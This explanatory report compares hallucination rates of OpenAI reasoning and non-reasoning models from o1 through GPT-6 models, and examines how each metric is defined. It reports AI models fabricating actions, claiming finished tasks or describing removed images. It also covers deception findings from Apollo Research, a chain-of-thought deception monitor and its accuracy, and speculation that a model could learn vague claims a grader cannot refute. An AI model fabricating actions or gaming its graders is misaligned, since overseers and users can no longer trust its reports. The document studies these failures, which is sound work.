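# Did reasoning models still hallucinate more after mid-2025?

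## What was the link between reasoning and hallucination, and how can one tell whether it lasted?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a chain of thought before it answers. The first was OpenAI's o1, in late 2024. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In early 2025, some of the strongest reasoning models made up facts more often than the models they replaced. Nobody outside the companies, and perhaps nobody inside them, could say whether this was caused by reasoning itself or by flaws in those particular models.

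Reasoning training comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of long written-out reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly mathematics, logic and code. Some developers skip one of the steps. Both steps train the model to work through problems, which is a different skill from recalling facts such as who won a minor prize in 2010. Early reports were mixed on whether training the first skill improves the second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on factual questions after the training, while OpenAI found more hallucination in its newer reasoning model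 o3 than in o1. Many later models let the user switch thinking on and off (thinking mode) or choose how much of it the model does (reasoning effort).

What counts as a hallucination depends on the information available to the model. In a closed-book test, the model has only its memory, with no web search or documents, and its answer is judged on whether it is true. In a grounded test, the user supplies a document and the answer must stay within it. Even a true statement is unsupported if it comes from somewhere else, as *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, points out. In both settings the model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Fabricated actions, which are false claims by a model about what it did or saw, need separate tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025),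 o3 also sometimes said it had completed tasks that it had not.

### The result of April 2025

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI published the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' testing and safety. It includes results on PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people (OpenAI, 2025). The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, and accuracy was 47%, 59% and 36% respectively. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do poorly because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right and more wrong, but said that "more research is needed to understand the cause of these results."

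This was weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning. PersonQA is internal to OpenAI, and Willison (2025), writing on a personal blog a few days later, found no published details of it and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. On SimpleQA, a public test of short factual questions, the same system card reports hallucination rates of 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini, so the gap between o1 and o3 is 7 points, compared with 17 on PersonQA. The reported rates also change over time. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of its live ones, and o1's rate on PersonQA had been 20% in December 2024.

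TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling* reported one popular theory, that each extra stretch of reasoning gives a model another chance to go wrong, along with OpenAI's reply to the *New York Times* that reasoning models might not be inherently worse, only more verbose and adventurous. A personal blog post, *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, attributed the rise in hallucinations to a drop in abstentions and noted that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had changed in the same way. Switching off long thinking should help if it is the cause, but might do nothing if OpenAI had simply tuned its models to answer more readily.

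### Four comparisons

The claim that reasoning models hallucinate more can rest on any of four comparisons, and people have often cited one to support a conclusion that needs another.

The April 2025 result compares a new reasoning model with an older one. This comparison tests whether an upgrade made a model less factually reliable, and it is the right one for asking whether later products got better. But it is very weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because both models reason and anything else that OpenAI changed between o1 and o3 could be responsible. The link between reasoning and hallucination also looks loose among OpenAI's small reasoning models, whose rates on PersonQA varied widely. The o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025), published that January, reports a hallucination rate of 27.4% for o1-mini and 14.8% for its successor, o3-mini. Three months later, o4-mini's rate was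 48%.

One way to test the link is to compare a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model of about the same date, though the two also differ in nearly everything else. The first such results favoured reasoning. OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) reports PersonQA hallucination rates of 20% for o1 against 30% for GPT-4o, and 27% for o1-mini against 52% for GPT-4o-mini. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (February 2025) gives GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, a hallucination rate of 37.1% on SimpleQA, against 44% for o1 and 61.8% for GPT-4o. The conclusion about reasoning therefore depends on which non-reasoning model one compares with o1. GPT-4.5's lower rate is also at least partly due to pretraining, since the model was OpenAI's big investment in more pretraining as the rival way of improving models, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* credits that approach with lowering hallucination rates.

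A gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models that held across many pairs from many developers would be stronger evidence than a gap in any one pair, but it still would not show what caused it. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests what models do when they have no knowledge to draw on, found higher hallucination rates in its reasoning models than in its non-reasoning ones. But raising the reasoning level of a single model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, did not increase its rate, which was lower at medium than at low. At medium and high, the model often ran past the token limit, which makes this result slightly less clear.

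**Comparing one model with thinking on and off** isolates the effect of thinking while answering, because the model's size, training data and weights stay the same. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against a reference world whose facts the testers control, ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning disabled and at three levels of effort. Its overall hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning disabled and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% with thinking at maximum.

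Comparing a model with its thinking switched on and off can miss the effects of training. A model with thinking off has still been through reasoning training, and if it learned to guess during that training, it will probably guess in both settings and the comparison will show no difference. The comparison also has smaller problems. An unchanged average can hide questions that a model gets right without thinking and wrong after thinking, the failure that *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) aims to reduce. Yu and colleagues add that in one such test of the Qwen3 model, the prompts and sampling settings changed along with the mode, and that thinking can alter how willing a model is to answer.

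**Two training runs that differ only in the reasoning step.** This is the experiment that would settle whether reasoning training makes a model fabricate. Yu and colleagues write down what it would have to show. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability that the training step causes and ΔF the change in factual reliability, both on scales where higher is better. The step carries a real trade-off if

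$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F ,$$

where the two margins δ are the smallest gain and loss worth caring about, and the experimenters fix them in advance. Both runs must start from the same base model, share every other training choice and face the same questions and graders. Of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues checked against this standard, none met it, and none would have met it even with the requirements on margins and statistical reporting dropped. They are careful to call this a finding about how people have designed and reported studies. It does not show that the harm is absent.

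The closest work compares a reasoning model with the model it was trained from. Yao and colleagues did this where they could, and found that whether factual accuracy rose or fell depended on the training recipe. But the recipes differ in data and rewards as well as in their steps, and for some pairs the true starting model was unavailable, so they used a sibling model instead. Another approach is to look within a single training run. Atmakuru (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected the false statements that six open models produced during reinforcement learning and tracked what became of them. When the training rewarded a hallucination, the model was on average 7.23% less likely to abstain from it later. This is good evidence for one mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of o3's 33% hallucination rate that mechanism caused. *Towards a Mechanistic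 Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describes the question as still debated for models that went through the complete recipe.

Whether the link lasted is at least two questions. If o3's successors hallucinate less than o3, the April 2025 rates were not a permanent feature of reasoning models as products. But reasoning training might still raise the rate in every one of them, while something else in the training lowers it by more. Only the last two comparisons provide evidence about that, and switching thinking on and off shows only the effect of reasoning at answer time.

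### What "hallucination rate" measures

These comparisons also need a measure, and the literature uses one name for several. The differences are easiest to see in SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It contains 4,326 questions with a single short answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). To make the test hard, they kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a hedged answer that contradicts the reference counts as incorrect. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Papers also differ on what the test is for. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, describes SimpleQA as a test of factuality.

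OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the full split for two small reasoning models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which replaced it in August 2025. Out of every hundred questions o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained on 1. The newer model got 22 right and 26 wrong and abstained on 52. Write *c* for right answers, *i* for wrong ones and *a* for abstentions, each per hundred questions. Then:

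| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + i + a) | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | i / (c + i + a) | 75% | 26% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | c / (c + i) | 24% | 46% |
| F-score | harmonic mean of the two accuracies | 24% | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | i / (i + a) | 99% | 33% |
| Right minus wrong | c − i | −51 | −4 |

The older model is slightly more accurate, by two points. That lead is smaller than the change in o4-mini's own accuracy since April 2025, when it was 20%. Yao and colleagues use accuracy to measure hallucination, and by that measure the model with nearly three times as many false answers would rank as more truthful.

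Every other row favours the newer model, but by very different margins. The error rate, which OpenAI calls the "hallucination rate" on this test, fell by about two thirds. The improvement is smaller among the questions each model answered: 54% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers are wrong, against 76% of o4-mini's. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones, and abstained 51 more times. Its error rate fell largely because it abstained where the older model guessed, not because it answered more questions correctly.

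Whether that counts as a cure for hallucination is partly a matter of taste, because each measure weighs right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently. Accuracy rewards guessing, since an abstention never counts as right. A model can bring its error rate to zero by refusing every question. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score still rewards a weak model for guessing whenever it is at least half sure. They also describe a score that avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty *p* for each wrong answer, though the choice of *p* is somewhat arbitrary. For the two models here, the choice hardly matters. o4-mini scores higher only if *p* is below about 0.04, which means accepting some 25 wrong answers for one more right answer.

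The last two rows come from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of 6,000 questions by the firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so the score is right answers minus wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. Both small models score below zero, which is worse than a model that never answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. Their hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers, a category SimpleQA lacks. It measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it does not know, but not how often it does not know. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong and never abstains has an error rate of 10% but a hallucination rate of 100%. A model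 with 10 right, 30 wrong and 60 abstentions makes three times as many errors but has a hallucination rate of 33%. Jackson and colleagues also tell each model beforehand that abstaining is better than being wrong, and a test without that instruction may well get fewer abstentions.

Other benchmarks define "hallucination rate" in still other ways. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports two hallucination rates, one of which is divided by the number of answers a model attempted, excluding abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health-care agents, counts refusals as incorrect and measures the share of incorrect responses that were not refusals, which is close to the AA-Omniscience definition. The hallucination rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA could therefore be correctly reported as 26%, 54% or 33%, depending on the definition.

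The same arithmetic changes how the April 2025 result looks. OpenAI does not state the denominator for PersonQA. If it is all questions, as on SimpleQA, o1 left 37% of questions unanswered, o4-mini 16% and o3 only 8%. The AA-Omniscience rate would be about 30% for o1, 75% for o4-mini and 80% for o3, which makes o3 the worst of the three. Right minus wrong would be 31 for o1, 26 for o3 and −12 for o4-mini, which puts o3 close behind o1. Compared with o1, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Much of the doubling in the hallucination rate from o1 to o3 therefore looks like a change in willingness to answer, with the extra answers wrong more often than right. o3-mini's low rate also comes from how often it answered. It got 21.7% right and 14.8% wrong, so it must have left more than 60% of the questions unanswered.

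A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so its errors can be measured per claim or per response. A claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are false. A response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one false claim, though OpenAI counts only major errors in its version. On SimpleQA, where each answer makes one claim, both rates equal the share of attempted answers that are wrong. For longer answers, suppose 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors fall independently. An answer with 15 claims then has a 26% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance. A model that started making more claims per answer, as OpenAI suggested of its reasoning models in 2025, would therefore have a much higher response-level rate even if its claim-level rate had not changed.

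## Did GPT-5's thinking mode hallucinate less than o3 and than non-reasoning models?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than four months after o3. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of two main models and a router that chose between them for each message. The fast, non-reasoning model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3. Reducing hallucinations was one of the main aims of training, according to the system card OpenAI published the same day. Because gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking are separate models, a difference between their hallucination rates doesn't measure the effect of turning on thinking in a single model.

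In the system card, gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 on every factuality test, with margins ranging from six points on SimpleQA to a factor of more than five on long answers. The comparison with non-reasoning models depends much more on the test. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't include PersonQA results, so it can't be compared directly with the PersonQA numbers that caused alarm in April.

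### Questions from ChatGPT users

The first test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could search the web. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI reported the share of claims with any error, the share of answers with at least one major error, and the number of correct claims in an average answer:

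| Model | Type | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | reasoning | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | non-reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | non-reasoning | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The hallucination rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than o3's at the claim level and 78% lower at the response level. The fast model's rates were 26% and 44% lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), rounds the response-level improvements to about 80% and 45%. It describes them as fewer responses with "a factual error" and does not mention that only major errors count.

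On this test, o3 made false claims about as often as GPT-4o, and its response-level rate was only 1.4 points higher. gpt-5-thinking stands out because it made less than half as many false claims as the non-reasoning model released alongside it. But OpenAI doesn't report how often each model searched the web, so some of that advantage could come from searching more often.

A model can also lower its response-level rate by making fewer claims. Estimates from the chart put the average o3 answer at about 8.8 claims, of which 1.1 were false, and the average gpt-5-thinking answer at about 7.5, of which 0.3 were false. At o3's error rate, just under one of gpt-5-thinking's 7.5 claims would have been false, so making fewer claims explains roughly a fifth of the fall in false claims per answer. The rest comes from getting a larger share of claims right. The average gpt-5-thinking answer also contained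 about 0.5 fewer correct claims than o3's. Making fewer claims mattered more for gpt-5-main, where the same calculation attributes more than two fifths of the improvement over GPT-4o to it.

It is harder to judge how far to trust the grader. OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI doesn't say how many claims were assessed or which models they came from.

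The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. The grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as false. For the grader and people to disagree on 25% of a random sample, people would have to reject at least 12% of all claims after the grader had accepted them, which fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the disagreements. The most likely explanation is that the sample contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had flagged. In that case, the 75% gives little idea of how many false claims the grader missed.

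The absolute rates are also unreliable because they changed between tests. In December 2025, OpenAI ran a similar test for a later model and included gpt-5-thinking. According to the news site Aigazine, gpt-5-thinking had errors in 1.1% of its claims and major errors in 7.3% of its answers. The first rate is a quarter of what it was in August and the second is 50% higher, so the prompts, the grading or the model must have changed. Comparisons between models in the same run are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

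### Long answers from memory

OpenAI also took open-ended prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact's questions were written by a language model and call for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places. FActScore's prompts call for biographies of notable people. OpenAI ran the models with browsing on and, as a closed-book test, with browsing off.

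This time o3 graded the responses in two steps. It first listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt as a self-contained sentence. New instances of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten, with up to three web searches per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure. When the tested model had no browsing, OpenAI told the grader to disregard claims about what information exists online, which the model could not check. OpenAI published both grading prompts, but not how it counted claims marked "unsure".

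These are the claim-level rates from OpenAI's chart for browsing off and, after the slash, from OpenAI's chart for browsing on, which leaves out the non-reasoning models:

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% / 0.7% | 1.4% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% / 0.6% | 1.8% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% / 0.9% | 3.1% / 1.9% | 7.8% / 2.1% |
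| o3 | 5.9% / 4.5% | 7.9% / 5.1% | 24.2% / 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% / 3.1% | 9.6% / 4.1% | 37.7% / 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% / – | 1.3% / – | 6.9% / – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% / – | 1.1% / – | 5.6% / – |

The system card's text compares the GPT-5 reasoning models only with o3 and o4-mini, and concludes that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3. The launch announcement says about six times fewer. Both figures describe the table fairly, but the table's last two rows change what the improvement means.

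When writing biographies from memory, o3 got almost one claim in four wrong, while GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, got about one in eighteen wrong. On the two LongFact sets, o3's error rate was roughly seven times GPT-4o's. So on this test, unlike the previous one, the reasoning models of April 2025 were outliers, and o4-mini did even worse than o3 on biographies. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking was close to GPT-4o's, slightly higher on LongFact and slightly lower on biographies. OpenAI gives no sample sizes or error margins for these charts, and differences of a few tenths of a point on LongFact probably aren't meaningful.

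This is strong evidence that reasoning models don't have to make up more facts than non-reasoning ones when they answer from memory. It's much weaker evidence that reasoning training doesn't increase hallucinations, since OpenAI worked on reducing them at the same time.

gpt-5-thinking-mini matched gpt-5-thinking's claim-level hallucination rate on biographies, although it answers only 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 55% for the larger model. A model with less factual knowledge can only match that rate by being more selective about the claims it makes. It may have left out doubtful details or written much shorter answers, but OpenAI's charts for these benchmarks don't include the number of claims.

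### Could the grader, the length or the browsing explain the gap?

One objection is that OpenAI's own model did the grading, and language models used as judges sometimes favour their own work. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models judge more than 5,000 answers and used human ratings of the same answers to control for quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted, and they also favoured other models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several other studies in which judges favoured models from their own family.

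The bias isn't universal. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of models that judge how well other models use software tools, found no overall preference in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for its own outputs. GPT-5.4 overrated itself only on the measure of whether steps were in the right order.

If o3 favoured its own answers when grading, it would have marked too few of its own claims as false, and the true gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking would be even wider than reported. A preference for OpenAI's models in general would have helped all seven models in the table. Careless grading can't produce a sixfold gap by itself either, because random mistakes affect every model and tend to pull their rates together. The grader also can't have wrongly marked many claims as false, because with browsing on it marked only 0.6% to 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's claims that way.

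Still, OpenAI reported no human check of this second grader. The 75% agreement was for the grader of ChatGPT prompts. Results from other automatic fact-checkers give a rough idea of how often it might agree with people. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared several fact-checkers with the majority vote of three people on 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's original method, which looks only at one Wikipedia page, agreed with the majority on 70% of claims. SAFE, which runs web searches for each claim much as o3 did, agreed on 84%.

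A more worrying possibility is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 against a similar grader. OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and used the score as a reward in training. It doesn't say whether it did the same for factual errors. If it did, gpt-5-thinking may have learned partly to write claims that such a grader cannot refute, for instance by staying vague, and other people's tests would show a smaller improvement.

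The comparison may also depend on answer length. OpenAI's rates reward a model for every false claim it leaves out but don't penalise it for leaving out true ones. Researchers often score LongFact differently. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to be more factual in long answers, asks each model for as many details as possible and scores the answers with F1@100, which combines the share of claims that are correct with the number of correct facts. gpt-5-thinking might have a smaller lead on that measure, or none over GPT-4o.

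Longer answers also tend to have a higher share of false claims. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words and of about 500 words, changing nothing else, and the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. On LongFact topics it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. They attribute most of this drop to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably and turning to less reliable ones. Planting a false statement in the first sentence of a biography didn't make the rest less accurate.

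Longer answers may have contributed to o3's higher error rate, since OpenAI said in April that o3 tended to make more claims overall. But length could explain the whole gap only if o3 got worse with length much faster than GPT-4o does. Making the answers five times as long less than doubled GPT-4o's error rate on biographies, from 5.5% to 9.5%, while o3's rate was six and a half times that of gpt-5-thinking. Nobody has published the effect of length on o3's error rate.

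Browsing made little difference to the ratio between the two reasoning models' error rates. o3's rate was 5.4 to 6.5 times that of gpt-5-thinking with browsing off and 5.7 to 6.4 times with it on. Browsing did lower the rates themselves, most of all for biographies, where o3's fell from 24.2% to 5.7%. However, o4-mini's rate on LongFact concepts rose from 2.3% to 3.1%, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. A user of o3 with web search would therefore have seen far fewer errors than a developer who used the model without it.

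The advantage of gpt-5-thinking over non-reasoning models was large on the ChatGPT prompts, where all the models could browse, and absent on LongFact when they couldn't. This suggests that browsing accounts for much of the advantage. But the prompts also differed, and OpenAI did not run gpt-5-main or GPT-4o on LongFact with browsing on, which would have separated the two explanations.

### Short questions and health questions

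SimpleQA avoids most of the trouble with graders, because each question has a fixed reference answer. It is also where GPT-5 improved least. The table gives accuracy and error rate from OpenAI's results without web access, and the remainder, which is the share of questions each model left unanswered:

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
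| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |

Gpt-5-thinking improved slightly on o3, as OpenAI says. It gave six fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, and five of those six became abstentions. When it didn't produce the right answer, it still gave a wrong one 89% of the time rather than abstaining, compared with almost 100% for o3 and 93% for GPT-4o. Abstention rose sharply only in the smaller models, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini.

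The models also rank differently on SimpleQA's hard factual questions than on long answers. Both reasoning models made fewer errors than both non-reasoning ones, and o3 beat GPT-4o by six points, even though it was much worse than GPT-4o at writing biographies from memory. One possible reason is that SimpleQA fixes what the model has to make a claim about, while a biography lets the model choose. o3 may have known at least as much as GPT-4o but been much worse at stopping where its knowledge ran out. OpenAI's results fit that explanation but don't test it directly.

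A six-point gain on this test isn't much bigger than the changes between versions of one model. o3's error rate had fallen from 51% in April, while the fast GPT-5 model's rate rose. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported an error rate of 49% for the 15 August version and 52% for a 3 October update meant to respond better to users in distress. GPT-4o's rate in the original card was also 52%, so within two months the non-reasoning model had lost its small gain over GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

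The improvement was also large on health questions. OpenAI's HealthBench grades models' responses in realistic health conversations against criteria written by physicians. For the system card, OpenAI selected difficult examples that test for hallucination, each validated by at least two physicians, and reported an eightfold reduction in hallucinations from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. The machine-learning company Weights & Biases gives the underlying rates in *GPT 5 Benchmark Scores* as 1.6% for GPT-5 with thinking, 3.6% without, 12.9% for o3 and 15.8% for GPT-4o. Thinking mode again hallucinated less than the non-reasoning model of the same generation, and o3 again hallucinated slightly less than GPT-4o.

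By themselves, three of the four kinds of test don't show that o3 was clearly less truthful than the non-reasoning model before it. The exception is long answers from memory, where o3 did far worse. The claim that GPT-5 proves OpenAI fixed a defect of reasoning models therefore depends mainly on that one kind of test.

### False claims about actions

OpenAI counts fabricated actions as deception, along with answers that misrepresent the model's own reasoning. Three of its deception tests gave the model a task it couldn't complete. An honest model should report the problem in each case. The first was a coding task with an obstacle the model couldn't remove. The second was a question that required web research, but the browsing tool was broken. The third used CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed.

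The share of deceptive answers fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for gpt-5-thinking on the coding tasks, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% with missing images. In the coding test, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking had a lower rate than o3 for 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. These are the largest improvements in the system card, but the tasks closely resemble some of gpt-5-thinking's training, so the results may overstate how well it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

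A fourth test, AbstentionBench by Kirichenko and colleagues, gives some support to that suspicion. It contains questions that are underspecified, rest on a false premise or have no answer. gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, up from 44% for o3, but still tried to answer the rest.

OpenAI also used a model to monitor the chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On an internal set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it detected 84% of the deceptive cases. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, failing to cite sources when its instructions required them, though it often had no relevant source to cite. The overall reduction of a little over half is smaller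 than in any of the three staged tests but probably closer to what users experienced.

All these comparisons are with o3. OpenAI didn't test gpt-5-main or GPT-4o for fabricated actions. It notes that non-reasoning models may have the same problem but are harder to study because they have no chain of thought to monitor. The results can show that gpt-5-thinking was more honest than o3, but not whether reasoning models fabricate actions more often than non-reasoning models.

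Outside testers agree that gpt-5-thinking deceives less often than o3, but disagree on how often. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found covert or deceptive actions in roughly 4% of gpt-5-thinking's runs and 8% of o3's, on tasks designed to elicit them. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* later applied a stricter definition of deception to one impossible coding task, which lowered the rate on that task from 57% to 2.1%.

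The result for missing images has held up least well. In March 2026, *MIRAGE* (2026) reported a test made up entirely of questions about images that the testers had removed. The frontier models it covered, including GPT-5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, far above 9%. But *MIRAGE* used different questions from OpenAI's test, and small differences in wording seem to matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the company repeated its own missing-image test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the rate was 54% with lenient instructions about answer format and 88.8% with strict ones, such as a demand for a single integer. With strict instructions, the model tended to give an integer instead of pointing out that the chart was missing.

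## What did OpenAI report for its models after GPT-5?

OpenAI reported fewer hallucinations for most of the reasoning models that followed GPT-5. The exception was GPT-5.1 Thinking, which did slightly worse than GPT-5. But OpenAI kept changing the prompts, the baseline model and the level of reasoning effort, so the results can't be compared directly from one release to the next. They are fairly good evidence that the other models improved on their baselines, but weak evidence of how far the hallucination rate has fallen since August 2025.

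The table below shows the main results. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 results come from Aigazine's account of the GPT-5.2 system card. The July and August 2026 results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), a shorter card for an update to the same models. The September results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the October rates come from Blake's *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (2026). GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Astra is more capable than Sol.

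| Model | Test prompts | Baseline | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | similar to ordinary ChatGPT use | GPT-5 Thinking | thinking mode | false claims 1.5%, up from 1.1%; answers with a major error 8.8%, up from 7.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | the same | GPT-5.1 Thinking | thinking mode | false claims 0.8%; answers with a major error 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | chats flagged by users for errors | GPT-5.5 | several levels | slightly fewer errors |
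| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | three difficult sets | GPT-5.5 Instant | lowest | about 60% fewer errors on all three |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | the same three sets | GPT-5.5 Instant | lowest | over 60% fewer on one set, about 30% fewer on two |
| GPT-6 Astra | chats flagged by users for errors | GPT-5.6 Sol | several levels | substantially fewer errors |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | an internal OpenAI benchmark | probably GPT-5.6 Terra | low | errors 16.7%, down from 53.6% |

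### The step back at GPT-5.1

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of false claims rose by about a third and the share of answers with a major error rose by about a fifth. With GPT-5.2, these rates fell to 27% and 21% below GPT-5's, respectively. Aigazine's headline figure, a reduction of 30 to 40%, is larger, apparently because it uses GPT-5.1 as the baseline.

The rise at GPT-5.1 is small enough that chance could explain some of it. Aigazine reports that OpenAI used thousands of prompts. If each model answered 2,000 of them, the 1.5-point increase in answers with a major error would be a little under two standard errors, and the later 3-point drop would be more than three and a half.

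GPT-5.1 also wrote much longer answers, at least to health questions. On HealthBench, OpenAI reports average lengths of 2,904 characters for GPT-5, 4,222 for GPT-5.1 and 2,645 for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.1's answers to ordinary prompts were also 45% longer than GPT-5's, and it made errors at the same rate per character, the share of answers with a major error would have risen from 7.3% to about 10%. The reported share was lower, at 8.8%, so length could explain the whole rise per answer. It probably doesn't explain the whole rise per claim, because the error rate per claim grew only slowly with length in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

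Later models wrote shorter answers. By July 2026, Sol's answers on HealthBench averaged 1,764 characters, 39% fewer than GPT-5's. Shorter answers may therefore account for some of the later improvement per answer.

### Testing on earlier models' mistakes

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured whether each new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. OpenAI also found that its larger models tended to be more factual than its smaller ones.

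Choosing prompts this way can favour a new model. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of prompts, and their errors are unrelated. If OpenAI retests both on the prompts the older model got wrong, the older model will repeat many of its mistakes, while the newer one will be wrong only about 10% of the time. The newer model will look much better even though the two are equally reliable. How much this affected Sol depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI doesn't state. It could explain why Sol reduced repeats of old errors more than it reduced errors overall.

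The August update provides a partial check on whether the choice of prompts created the improvement, because OpenAI used three sets of prompts and only one consisted of flagged conversations. Another contained prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, and the third contained difficult medical, legal and financial questions. As with GPT-5, a grading model with web access checked the answers. Sol's error rates fell by roughly 60% on all three sets, and Luna's fell by about 30% on both the flagged and the fact-heavy sets. If the choice of prompts had created most of the improvement, the gain should have been largest on the flagged set.

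Sol's results also show how much the choice of baseline matters. In July, Sol made "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5. In August, an updated Sol made about 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model in ChatGPT. The update may have helped, but much of the difference between the two results probably comes from comparing Sol with a weaker model.

### One model with an effort slider

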